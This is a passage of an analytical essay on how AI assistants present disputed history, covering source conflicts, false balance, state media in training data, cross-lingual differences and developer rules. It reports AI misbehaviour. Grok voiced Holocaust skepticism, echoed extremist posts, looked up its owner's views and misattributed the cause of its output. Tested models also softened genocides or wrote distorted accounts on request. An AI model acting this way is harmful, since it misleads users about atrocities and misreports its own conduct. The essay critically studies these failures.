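Cattan and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested models on a wider range of disagreements. They collected 458 questions, retrieved about nine web pages for each and had trained annotators decide whether and why the pages disagreed. The right kind of answer depends on the reason for the disagreement. If some pages are out of date, the model should use the newest figure. If a page is wrong, the model should ignore it. If opinions or research findings conflict, as when historians have reached no consensus, the model should summarize the debate neutrally.

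Models did worst on questions with conflicting opinions. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the right kind of answer to only 36.2 percent of these questions, usually because it presented a single view or strongly favoured one. The figure rose to 73.3 percent when the model first had to name the type of conflict, and to 87.9 percent when the researchers gave it the correct type. On questions where the pages agreed, naming the type slightly lowered the share of suitable answers, from 78.4 to 74.7 percent.

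The Turkish account of 1915 doesn't fit these categories well. If the assistant treats it as a conflicting opinion, it should summarize both sides neutrally, which risks false balance. If it treats the account as misinformation, it should leave it out, and users won't learn what the Turkish government believes. Identifying the type of conflict improved the answers most, but here the model would have to make the main historical judgement to do it. Even the best model in the study identified the type correctly only 65.3 percent of the time.

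Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results from instructions in *ConflictScore*. They gave three models web pages that disagreed about contentious questions and asked each model for 100 short reports under each instruction. They counted the claims in each report that some pages supported and others contradicted. With no guidance on disagreement, 51.3 percent of GPT-5.4-Mini's claims were of this kind. Detailed rules about hedging, attributing claims and noting conflicts reduced the share only to 50.2 percent. For Qwen3-32B, the same rules raised the share from 53.9 to 55.8 percent.

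This seems to contradict the summaries of Vlad's raid, where an instruction made a large difference, but the same sentence may score well on one test and badly on the other. "Romanian sources call the raid a victory, while Turkish sources call it a failure" would earn full marks for neutrality. The newer test first splits a report into single claims, so that sentence could become two claims, each contradicted by some page. The researchers suggest this explanation, and if they are right, their figures understate how much the instructions helped.

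The same study also tested showing models the conflicts in their sources and asking them to answer again. On multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, this raised the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 84.9 to 89.0 percent. But it sometimes turned a correct answer into a wrong one. One model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages said that chewing was illegal too.

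The models in both studies were small or are now well behind the best available, so current assistants may do better.

### Two sides and the weight of opinion

False balance misleads readers even when they have the information to correct for it. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed 393 people the results of a poll of economists on one of four questions. The economists largely agreed on two of the questions. For example, 93 percent thought a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2 percent disagreed. Some participants saw only the percentages. Others also saw a comment from one economist on each side and knew how Koehler had chosen the comments.

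On questions where economists largely agreed, people who read the two comments, one from each side, thought there was less agreement than people who saw only the percentages did. They were also less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on questions that divided economists, so quoting one expert from each side did the most harm where one side had hardly any support.

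Stating the consensus still helps. Northwestern University (2022) describes experiments on climate change by Megan Imundo and David Rapp in which emphasizing the agreement among experts reduced the weight readers gave to people who deny climate change. Together, the two studies suggest that an assistant should say where most experts stand and avoid presenting the views as equals. But neither study tested history or answers from an AI.

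An assistant that told a model only to preserve the conflict over 1915 might produce this:

> Armenian historians say that the Ottoman government committed genocide against the Armenians in 1915. Turkish officials say that the Armenians died during a wartime relocation.

Each sentence is true, but the answer makes the issue look like a quarrel between two nations. It leaves out the many historians who are neither Armenian nor Turkish, and it doesn't say that the two sides agree on some of the facts. Applying due weight would give something like this:

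> In 1915 the Ottoman government deported Armenians from most of the empire. Estimates of the dead range from about 600,000 to 1.5 million, and the Turkish government accepts that a great many died. Most historians outside Turkey, and a growing number inside it, conclude that this was genocide. The Turkish government and a few scholars reject that conclusion and say there was no plan to kill the Armenians. Historians who call it genocide disagree about when Ottoman leaders decided on it.

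The answer still includes the Turkish position, and a reader can now tell how much scholarly support it has. The answer also separates the government's denial from the historians' real disagreement about timing.

An assistant can write "most historians" about 1915 because it has a century of scholarship to judge from. If only three people have written about a massacre, the assistant would do better to say so than to guess what most historians think.

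### Who picks the sources

The apparent balance of opinion depends on which sources the developer lists. With one Armenian and one Turkish source on the events of 1915, the split is one to one. Adding three Western historians who agree with the Armenian source makes it four to one, and adding the Turkish and Azerbaijani state news agencies makes it four to three. The evidence about 1915 is the same in each case, so an assistant shouldn't simply count sources.

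Governments make it easy to fill a list of sources with their own accounts, because they publish a great deal and rarely charge for it. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found 118 million state media articles in two large collections of web text used to train language models. They count independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media. Among the English pages, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. The last part of the rise happened mainly because independent broadcasters stopped letting software collect their pages.

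State media made up about 0.2 percent of English pages in 2025, but the share was much higher in some smaller languages, reaching 17.8 percent in Uyghur. Turkish outlets, nearly all state-controlled, had 3.4 million pages in languages other than English, more than outlets from any other country except Russia.

Li and colleagues also tested how retrieving such articles affects a model's answers. On territorial disputes, a country's state media moved the answers towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest for articles in English, which governments publish largely for foreign readers.

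A developer could exclude state-controlled outlets, but would have to decide which outlets count. State Media Monitor, the database that Li and colleagues used, classifies Al Jazeera as state-controlled, while Wikipedia's editors rate it as generally reliable. Both may be right, since a government can control an outlet that reports accurately on most subjects. On Gaza, though, the choice of list would determine whether the developer included Al Jazeera as a source.

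In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster (2026) tested 13 openly available models and found that they favored information from institutions, such as governments and newspapers, over information from individuals and social media. This is sensible for train timetables and rainfall, but it is a bad rule for a massacre, where the survivors are individuals and the institution may be the government that killed their families.

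Repeating the less credible source's information could reverse these preferences. Someone could therefore try to influence an assistant that compares sources by publishing the same claim on many websites. Schuster developed a defence that reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2 percent.

Comparing sources makes it harder for outsiders to control an assistant's answers, but it gives the developer more room to steer them. An answer now depends on which claims count as conflicting and how much weight each source gets, as well as on which sources are chosen. Publishing the list of sources would let critics check that choice, but not the other two decisions, which happen inside the model each time it answers.

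### Whether three sources are really three

Copies add no evidence, but many sources are neither copies nor fully independent. If three historians each read the same missionary's letters, their histories provide more evidence than one history but less than three independent ones. One historian may have caught another's mistake, but none could correct a mistake by the missionary.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, worked out such values exactly for artificial problems. Each problem had two sources with three reports each, and every report had a 65 percent chance of being right. When a source's three reports agreed, their combined value depended on how strongly their errors were correlated:

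| Correlation between the reports | Three agreeing reports are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 (errors unrelated) | 3 independent reports |
| 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1 |

Developers often deal with repetition by telling a model to count each source once. This is right for exact copies, but otherwise it discards useful evidence. When the reports' errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities without the instruction. They followed it in all 744 problems, and their answers with it were off by about 20 percentage points. GPT-6 Luna mostly failed to follow the instruction but improved slightly. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse with it when the errors were unrelated and better when the reports were copies.

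So the same sentence in a prompt can help one model and harm another. The researchers also told the models exactly how dependent the reports were, which nobody can do for history books. An assistant can at least compare footnotes to see whether two historians used the same archive, if it has retrieved the books and not just summaries.

### What readers do with the citations

Very few people open the sources behind an AI answer. The Pew study followed 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a cited source in only 1 percent of visits with an AI summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same people clicked ordinary search results on 8 percent of visits when Google showed an AI summary and 15 percent when it didn't. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of visits with a summary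 and 16 percent of those without. The study can't prove that the summaries caused these differences, but they remained after the researchers accounted for the kind of question and each person's habits.

People don't click on references much, even when asked to judge an answer. In Ouyang and Narechania's *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), 12 students assessed the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. They clicked most on ChatGPT's references, at a rate of only about 12 percent. They were still generally satisfied with the answers. With only 12 participants, this is weak evidence, but it fits the larger study.

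People seem to be more confident when an answer has references, whether or not they check them. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people were more confident in their own responses when an AI answer came with sources. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), participants spent longer on an answer that had references, but the researchers found no evidence that participants noticed when the links were invalid.

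Checking citations appears to reduce this misplaced trust. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people who checked citations trusted the answers less. Some of the citations were random, and when people checked those, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. This comparison rests on only 193 cases. Checking may also not be what lowered trust, since people who were already suspicious may be more likely to check.

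Those studies varied whether an answer had references, not whether the references were independent of one another. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) tested the effect of independence with invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group of 80 people read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts, and a second group read four that all cited the same expert. Both groups also read one pessimistic article. A third group read one optimistic article and one pessimistic article.

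People who read four articles citing different experts were 15 points more confident on a 100-point scale that the economy would improve than people who read just one optimistic article. When the four articles cited the same expert, readers were still 13 points more confident. The two-point difference was too small to be meaningful. Readers might have assumed that journalists check their experts, so the researchers repeated the experiment with essays by students who could not have checked anything, and got much the same result.

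Four articles that relied on the same expert therefore made readers more confident without giving them better grounds for confidence. Yousif and colleagues cite a study that found a similar pattern in blogs that deny climate change. More than 80 percent of the blogs it examined relied on one person, who claims to be an expert on polar bears but has done no research on them.

Since hardly anyone follows the links, an assistant could say in the answer itself that three histories rely on the same letters, but that may not be enough. Most of Yousif and colleagues' participants remembered which experts the articles had cited, and the result was the same when participants had to identify the experts before giving their opinion. None of these experiments tested whether reading accounts from opposing sides helps people judge a disputed event more accurately.

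## Answering from the assistant's own judgement

An assistant that compares several accounts already has to judge which of them deserve more weight. It could go further and treat every encyclopedia, archive and official statement as evidence, then give the conclusion it finds best supported. An error in one article would affect the answer less, and readers could dispute the reasoning. But the conclusion would depend on how the developer trained the model, which is much harder to inspect than an article.

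### What independence means for a language model

Historians also get their judgement from books and teachers, but they can go to an archive and read a letter that nobody has described before, and they face critics who trained elsewhere. A language model is trained on far more text than any historian has read, but only on text in digital form. Later in training, people or other models rate its answers by the developer's guidelines. An employee can also rewrite its standing instructions in minutes without retraining it.

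An assistant judges independently to the extent that its answer follows the evidence and ignores whatever has no bearing on what happened. Independence can't mean freedom from all outside influence, because that enters at every step. For example, an assistant's account of the 1915 killings of Armenians should change if an archive releases an order for them, but not because the user writes in Turkish, wants a museum label instead of an essay, or is using a product whose owner has strong views.

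### 500 disputed events

Ortu and colleagues tested five models on HistoricalMisinfo, their set of 500 disputed events from 45 countries and regions in the 20th and 21st centuries. For each event, they wrote a factual account based on mainstream scholarship and a distorted one that a government or political movement has promoted. One event is the Kyshtym disaster of 1957, when a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals. Soviet officials kept quiet about it or called it a small industrial accident. They used a language model to turn each event into 11 kinds of request, such as a plain question, a textbook passage, a museum label or a social media post.

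Three other models compared each answer with both accounts and voted on whether it was closer to the factual one. The researchers then repeated the test with requests for the distorted version. The table gives the share of answers that the majority did not place closer to the factual account.

| Model | Neutral request | Request for the distorted version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
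| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

Under neutral requests, the models rarely stated the distorted account as truth. The judges found this in 0.8 to 4.2 percent of the failed answers. Even for Mistral-7B, that is little more than 1 percent of all its answers. Most failures softened or left out the worst facts, for example by calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict", or gave both accounts equal standing. GPT-4.1-mini mostly softened the facts, while Grok-3-mini leaned more towards false balance. A reader who doesn't already know the history is unlikely to notice either problem.

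Some failures were probably due to ignorance. One request asked for a museum label about a significant Soviet industrial accident in 1957, without naming Kyshtym, and the model invented a burst dam that killed hundreds of people. No government has promoted that story. The neutral rates therefore include both distortion and plain error.

The results also depend on the judges. One of the three judges failed 8.3 percent of GPT-4.1-mini's neutral answers and another failed 28.2 percent, although all three agreed on the best and worst models. Five people checked a sample of 30 answers, and the judges' majority verdict matched theirs about 86 percent of the time. No professional historian helped write the accounts or judge the answers.

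The right-hand column instead measures whether a model follows instructions. A typical request was for a social media post defending a country against "false accusations" about an event. A model that writes the post would not necessarily give the same account to someone who asked what happened. The high rates are still concerning, because people who read a museum label or news article never see the request behind it.

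All five models were small or mid-sized, and newer ones have long since overtaken them, so the percentages are a poor guide to current assistants. The differences between formats may last longer. Social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches drew the most failures, while fact checks and textbook passages were among those with the fewest. The events were the same each time, so the format affected how the models presented the history. But part of the gap comes from the scoring, because a request for debate arguments calls for both sides, and the judges could mark an answer down for including both.

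Failure rates also varied by country. They were 11.4 percent for events in Germany, 12.2 percent for Russia, and 22.7 percent for the United Kingdom. Iran had the highest rate, but that rate came from a single event. Ortu and colleagues left out Turkey because other cases already covered genocide denial, so the test can't show how these models would have described the events of 1915.

### The same question in another language

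Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked eleven models who invented or discovered 21 things that people in different countries claim credit for. They asked in twelve languages in June 2026 and analysed 75,896 answers. Most of the models, including GPT-5.3-chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3, were newer than those in HistoricalMisinfo.

Most answers handled the disputes well. About 60 percent left open who deserved the credit, and another 35 percent named a main inventor but also mentioned a rival or the dispute. Only 4.6 percent gave one name as settled fact. But the choice of language affected which names came up.

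| Claimant | Invention | Associated language | Named in that language | Named in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov | Radio | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng | Printing | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont | Airplane | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Antonio Meucci | Telephone | Italian | 89% | 83% |
| Wright brothers | Airplane | English | 99% | 98% |

After adjusting for answer length and other factors, the researchers found that asking in a claimant's language raised the odds of naming that claimant by about 80 percent. Models that would otherwise name a claimant half the time would instead do so about 64 percent of the time. As a check, the researchers included magnetic resonance imaging, whose main claimants are all associated with English, and found little or no effect of language there.

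An answer can mention Popov without crediting him, for example to reject his claim. A Russian user may also reasonably want to hear about him. Guey and colleagues mainly object that nobody tells users that the answer depends on the language. English speakers lose the most, because English answers favour inventors whom models name in every language anyway.

The researchers also checked whether Wikipedia could explain the pattern by adding the length of each claimant's article in each language to their analysis. The effect of language barely shrank. Article length is a crude measure of Wikipedia's influence, and an article's opening sentence may matter more, but the result suggests that a model learns national accounts from much more than one reference work.

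Users could get fuller answers by naming a rival claimant in their question. When the question mentioned two claimants, 3.1 percent of answers gave a single name as settled fact, compared with 11.2 percent when it didn't. But this helps only people who already know about the dispute. Someone who has never heard of the Romanian scientist Nicolae Paulescu can't ask whether he discovered insulin before Frederick Banting. Insulin was also the subject on which the models most often left out all rivals, in 23.6 percent of answers.

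In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025) tested 13 models on history more contested than the invention of the telephone. They gave the models 14 statements about Romania's past, in Romanian, Hungarian, English and Russian, and asked for a yes or no, then a score from 1 to 10, then an essay.

In all four languages, nearly all the models agreed that the wartime regime of Ion Antonescu was responsible for crimes during the Holocaust in Romania. They disagreed on national claims. In Hungarian, only 38 percent of the models, which would be 5 of the 13, sided with the overall majority on whether Transylvania was predominantly Romanian in 1918. In Russian, only 15 percent, or 2 models, sided with the majority on the early welfare record of the communist leader Nicolae Ceaușescu.

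The models also contradicted themselves within one language. Asked the same yes-or-no question four times, they gave the same answer every time in 75 percent of cases in English and Hungarian and 81 percent in Russian, so some of the differences between languages may be chance. The statement about Ceaușescu also called his contributions "irrefutable", a strong word whose translation could change the answer, and the models had to choose yes or no even when they lacked the information. Even so, an assistant that changes its answer when someone repeats the question isn't weighing evidence in any useful sense. Changing the format could also produce contradictions, with a model answering yes to a statement and then scoring it low.

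The Nature study that NPR mentioned traces one cause of such differences. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* explains that the researchers searched the Chinese part of a large public training set for text resembling state-coordinated media. They found more than 3.1 million matching documents, about 1.64 percent of the total and over 40 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Only about 12 percent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so removing official websites from the training data would have left most of the material.

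The researchers tested whether such text changes a model by training a small one further on scripted news. It then gave more favourable answers than the unmodified version nearly 80 percent of the time. People who compared commercial models' answers to political questions about China judged the Chinese-language answers more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. They found no such difference on questions unrelated to China. According to UC San Diego, the wider pattern across 37 countries is only a correlation. The experiment also concerned current politics more than history. Still, a developer that dropped Wikipedia to make its assistant more independent could make it rely more on text from governments that publish a great deal.

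### Accurate summaries that shift opinions

An assistant can influence people without getting any fact wrong. For *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read short accounts of two events. One was the Seattle general strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

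Some participants read summaries from Wikipedia. Others read summaries by GPT-4o, either in its default style or with a liberal or conservative slant the researchers had requested. All versions were factually accurate. The participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

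| Summary | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 |

The default summaries moved opinion about half as far from the Wikipedia average as the deliberately liberal ones did. The shift was small. If opinions roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the default summary would be more liberal than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54 percent of the time (50 percent would mean no difference). Shu and colleagues describe the shift as a move from a moderate stance to a somewhat liberal one, which seems to overstate a change from 3.47 to 3.57. The effect of the default summary was not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives when each group was analysed separately.

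The experiment compared GPT-4o with Wikipedia, not with a neutral standard, so it can't show which of the two was slanted. It measured opinions right after reading and covered only two events, though in a further check GPT-4o's default summaries of many similar events also tended to have a liberal framing. It tested only one model, which OpenAI has since retired from ChatGPT (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026).

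A shift of this size hardly matters for one reader, but a popular assistant could produce it in millions of people, all in the same direction. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* reports a related effect in simulations on data from real social networks, where small biases that an AI added to messages between people grew as they spread. Simple changes to the model's instructions controlled the biases, so whoever writes the instructions can reduce a slant or choose one.

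Readers can compare any two versions of a Wikipedia article. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Daniel Karell, one of the researchers behind the opinion study, contrasts this with the development of chatbots, which he calls "opaque".

### Grok and the Holocaust

A developer's choices can quickly alter an assistant's account of history, as Grok shows. In May 2025, a user of X, Elon Musk's social network, asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had murdered. Grok replied that mainstream sources put the number at about 6 million, but that it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence". The evidence for that number includes Nazi Germany's own records, censuses from before and after the war, and decades of research in archives across Europe.

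In the same week, Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects. xAI said that on 14 May someone had changed the instructions for Grok on X without authorization, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised stricter review and began publishing the instructions. Its statement dealt with the South African answers. Grok's output attributed its Holocaust reply to the same change, but this is weak evidence because a language model has no special access to information about who edited its instructions.

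Grok's skepticism could have arisen without sabotage. The instructions that xAI published that month described Grok as extremely skeptical and told it not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. When overwhelming evidence supports the mainstream account, such instructions push a model towards the few people who reject it, even though they may sound like a way to encourage independent judgement.

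In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted racist and antisemitic material on X. Shu and colleagues link this to new instructions that allowed "politically incorrect" claims. xAI apologized and said a code change active for 16 hours had led Grok to echo extremist posts by users.

That month, users also noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about Israel and the Palestinians. xAI explained that when the model was asked what it thought, it would look for the views of xAI or Musk. The company then instructed Grok to base its answers on "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The correction was sensible, but xAI could withdraw it as easily as it had made it.

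In the most serious case, in November 2025, Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau had been designed for disinfection against typhus with the pesticide Zyklon B, not for mass executions. The Nazis murdered about 1.1 million people at Auschwitz, most of them Jews and most of them in gas chambers. They also used Zyklon B there to kill lice, a fact Holocaust deniers have long exploited. Grok posted corrections after the Auschwitz Memorial and others objected.

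Denying the Holocaust is a crime in France, and Paris prosecutors added Grok's posts to an existing investigation of X over its algorithms. In February 2026 they searched X's Paris offices, a search Musk called a political attack.

In this case, a state was pressing a company towards the truth. Russia's law on the Second World War uses the same means to push companies away from it. An assistant that answers from its own judgement has no body of editors to resist either demand, so the outcome depends on how much the developer is willing to risk.

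### The rules that developers publish

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published long documents on how their assistants should behave. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an assistant should describe significant views fairly, "particularly those supported by reliable sources", and give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. This closely resembles Wikipedia's due weight rule, except that Wikipedia's editors may not weigh the evidence for themselves. Wikipedia's editors also publish a list of sources they consider reliable. The *Model Spec* has no such list, so users can't see how the model is supposed to decide which sources are reliable.

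The rules for factual questions differ from those for moral ones. The assistant should use evidence to answer whether the Earth is flat, but generally avoid taking a stance on whether euthanasia should be legal. It should state clearly that genocide is wrong. Whether a particular event was genocide doesn't fit neatly into any of these cases, because the answer depends on both evidence of intent and how genocide is defined.

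In OpenAI's Model Spec, the example answer about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 describes the event as "protests and massacre" and adds that China censors discussion of it. The assistant would break the rules by refusing to answer or by changing the subject to the square's cultural importance. OpenAI argues that refusing to discuss a polarizing event "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". The example does the company little harm, since it doesn't offer ChatGPT in China.

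The protection is weaker than the example suggests. OpenAI promises that when it adapts ChatGPT to a country, it won't override its more important rules unless the law requires it to. But the rule against avoiding sensitive topics has the lowest level of authority in the document, so this promise doesn't cover it. OpenAI does promise to be open about significant changes it makes because of local laws.

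Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can tell a model to argue from one political position, and users may never learn of the instruction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes objectivity as a default that only an explicit instruction can change. OpenAI pledges never to use its own instructions to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity on purpose, though this pledge doesn't cover an unintended slant from pretraining.

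*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's rules and favours judgement over fixed procedures. Claude should "disagree with experts when it has good reason to", and giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy counts as a form of dishonesty. The constitution compares relying on an AI with relying on an encyclopedia or a doctor, which people can reasonably do without checking every claim if the source is reliable and they have good reason to think so. Claude should present several perspectives where experts or the public lack consensus on the facts or the morality of an issue.

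Anthropic also wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views. Askell and colleagues explain that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them could have "an outsized effect on society", and they warn against a "homogenization of views". They also count misleading people through technically true statements or selective emphasis as deception. By that standard, an assistant would deceive its user if it mentioned only that more Turks than Armenians died in the war years, although this is true.

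The two companies differ on false statements. OpenAI's honesty rule is a default, and in one of its examples a business has the assistant deny knowing which model it runs on. Anthropic doesn't let businesses have Claude give users false information that could deceive them. Both companies allow one-sided writing on request. In OpenAI's example, the assistant should argue that Stalin was a good leader while noting the millions of deaths. Anthropic's rules don't treat a persuasive essay as a lie, because the user knows what they asked for. A model that followed either set of rules would therefore comply with some of HistoricalMisinfo's requests for a distorted version, and so fail them.

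OpenAI's staff write the Model Spec, and anyone at the company can propose changes. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world, who largely agreed with the rules. OpenAI changed some of the rules they disagreed with. It has updated the document several times since the October 2025 version. In August 2026, according to its release notes, it clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. That rule matters for questions such as "Why did the Allies invent the gas chambers?", because an assistant that answers without correcting the premise accepts Holocaust denial.

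OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the rules, and Anthropic admits something similar about Claude. For example, under the Model Spec, the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how a user phrases the question, yet OpenAI's models were among those that named different inventors in different languages.

### "Historical accuracy" as a condition of sale

Governments can also influence assistants through what they buy. On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The models must also be politically neutral, and the order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that developers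 should not build into them.

The order cites a real failure, in which an AI model, apparently Google's Gemini in early 2024, changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures. Few historians would defend those images, and the requirement, taken literally, is what any good reference work aims for.

But the order leaves open who decides what is accurate. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts. Its guidance deals mostly with paperwork, such as documentation of the model and a way for users to report bad answers, and doesn't list correct historical facts. That restraint is welcome, though companies have to guess what officials will object to. A company that loses a contract for breaking the principles may also have to pay for removing its model.

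The same administration also took sides on history in March 2025, when Trump ordered the removal of "improper ideology" from the Smithsonian's museums. A company that wants government contracts might reasonably conclude that a cautious answer about slavery is safer than a blunt one, even if no official has asked for caution. The administration's order on AI applies only to models that agencies buy, but a developer may find it simpler to change one model for everybody than to maintain two.

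### When overruling a source helps

The best argument for independence is that a capable model can catch a source's mistakes. Suppose an encyclopedia is wrong on 10 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and an assistant that has checked other evidence overrules it on 12. If the encyclopedia is wrong on 8 of those 12, the assistant corrects 8 errors and adds 4, which leaves 6 wrong answers. If the encyclopedia is wrong on only 4 of them, the assistant corrects 4 errors and adds 8, which leaves 14. Overruling the source improves accuracy if the assistant is right in more than half of the cases where they disagree.

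The assistant needs to be able to tell when the evidence against an entry is strong, but it doesn't have to know more than the encyclopedia about everything. An assistant that could read German and Polish records in seconds might have caught the false claim about an extermination camp in Warsaw years before Haaretz did. It could also find the information in a deleted paragraph about AGRA by reading the original research.

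None of the history studies described here tested whether assistants can do this. A developer could test it on dates, orders and death tolls for which good records exist, and let the assistant overrule its source only on the kinds of question where it is usually right. This test wouldn't cover classifications such as genocide.

Letting an assistant answer from its own judgement also gives its developer more power. Jimmy Wales had to argue in public with other editors when he wanted to change Wikipedia's sentence on Gaza, and he lost. At xAI, one person with access to Grok's instructions could change its answers for every user on X overnight. Companies can make such changes harder with internal reviews, but they decide whether to keep those reviews.

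The power extends to anyone who can put pressure on the developer. A government that dislikes an assistant's answer can search a single company's offices or threaten its contracts. Pressuring Wikipedia is harder because thousands of volunteers in many countries edit it, and the government can't identify most of them. Having several competing assistants helps less than one might hope, because their models tend to share errors and the largest developers want to sell to the same governments.

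When a developer publishes an assistant's instructions, as xAI now does for Grok, outsiders can compare versions much as they can with a Wikipedia article. But a developer can also change how an assistant describes the past by retraining the model on different examples. Retraining leaves no public record, so users who noticed that the assistant had begun to write "events of 1915" would have no way to find out why.
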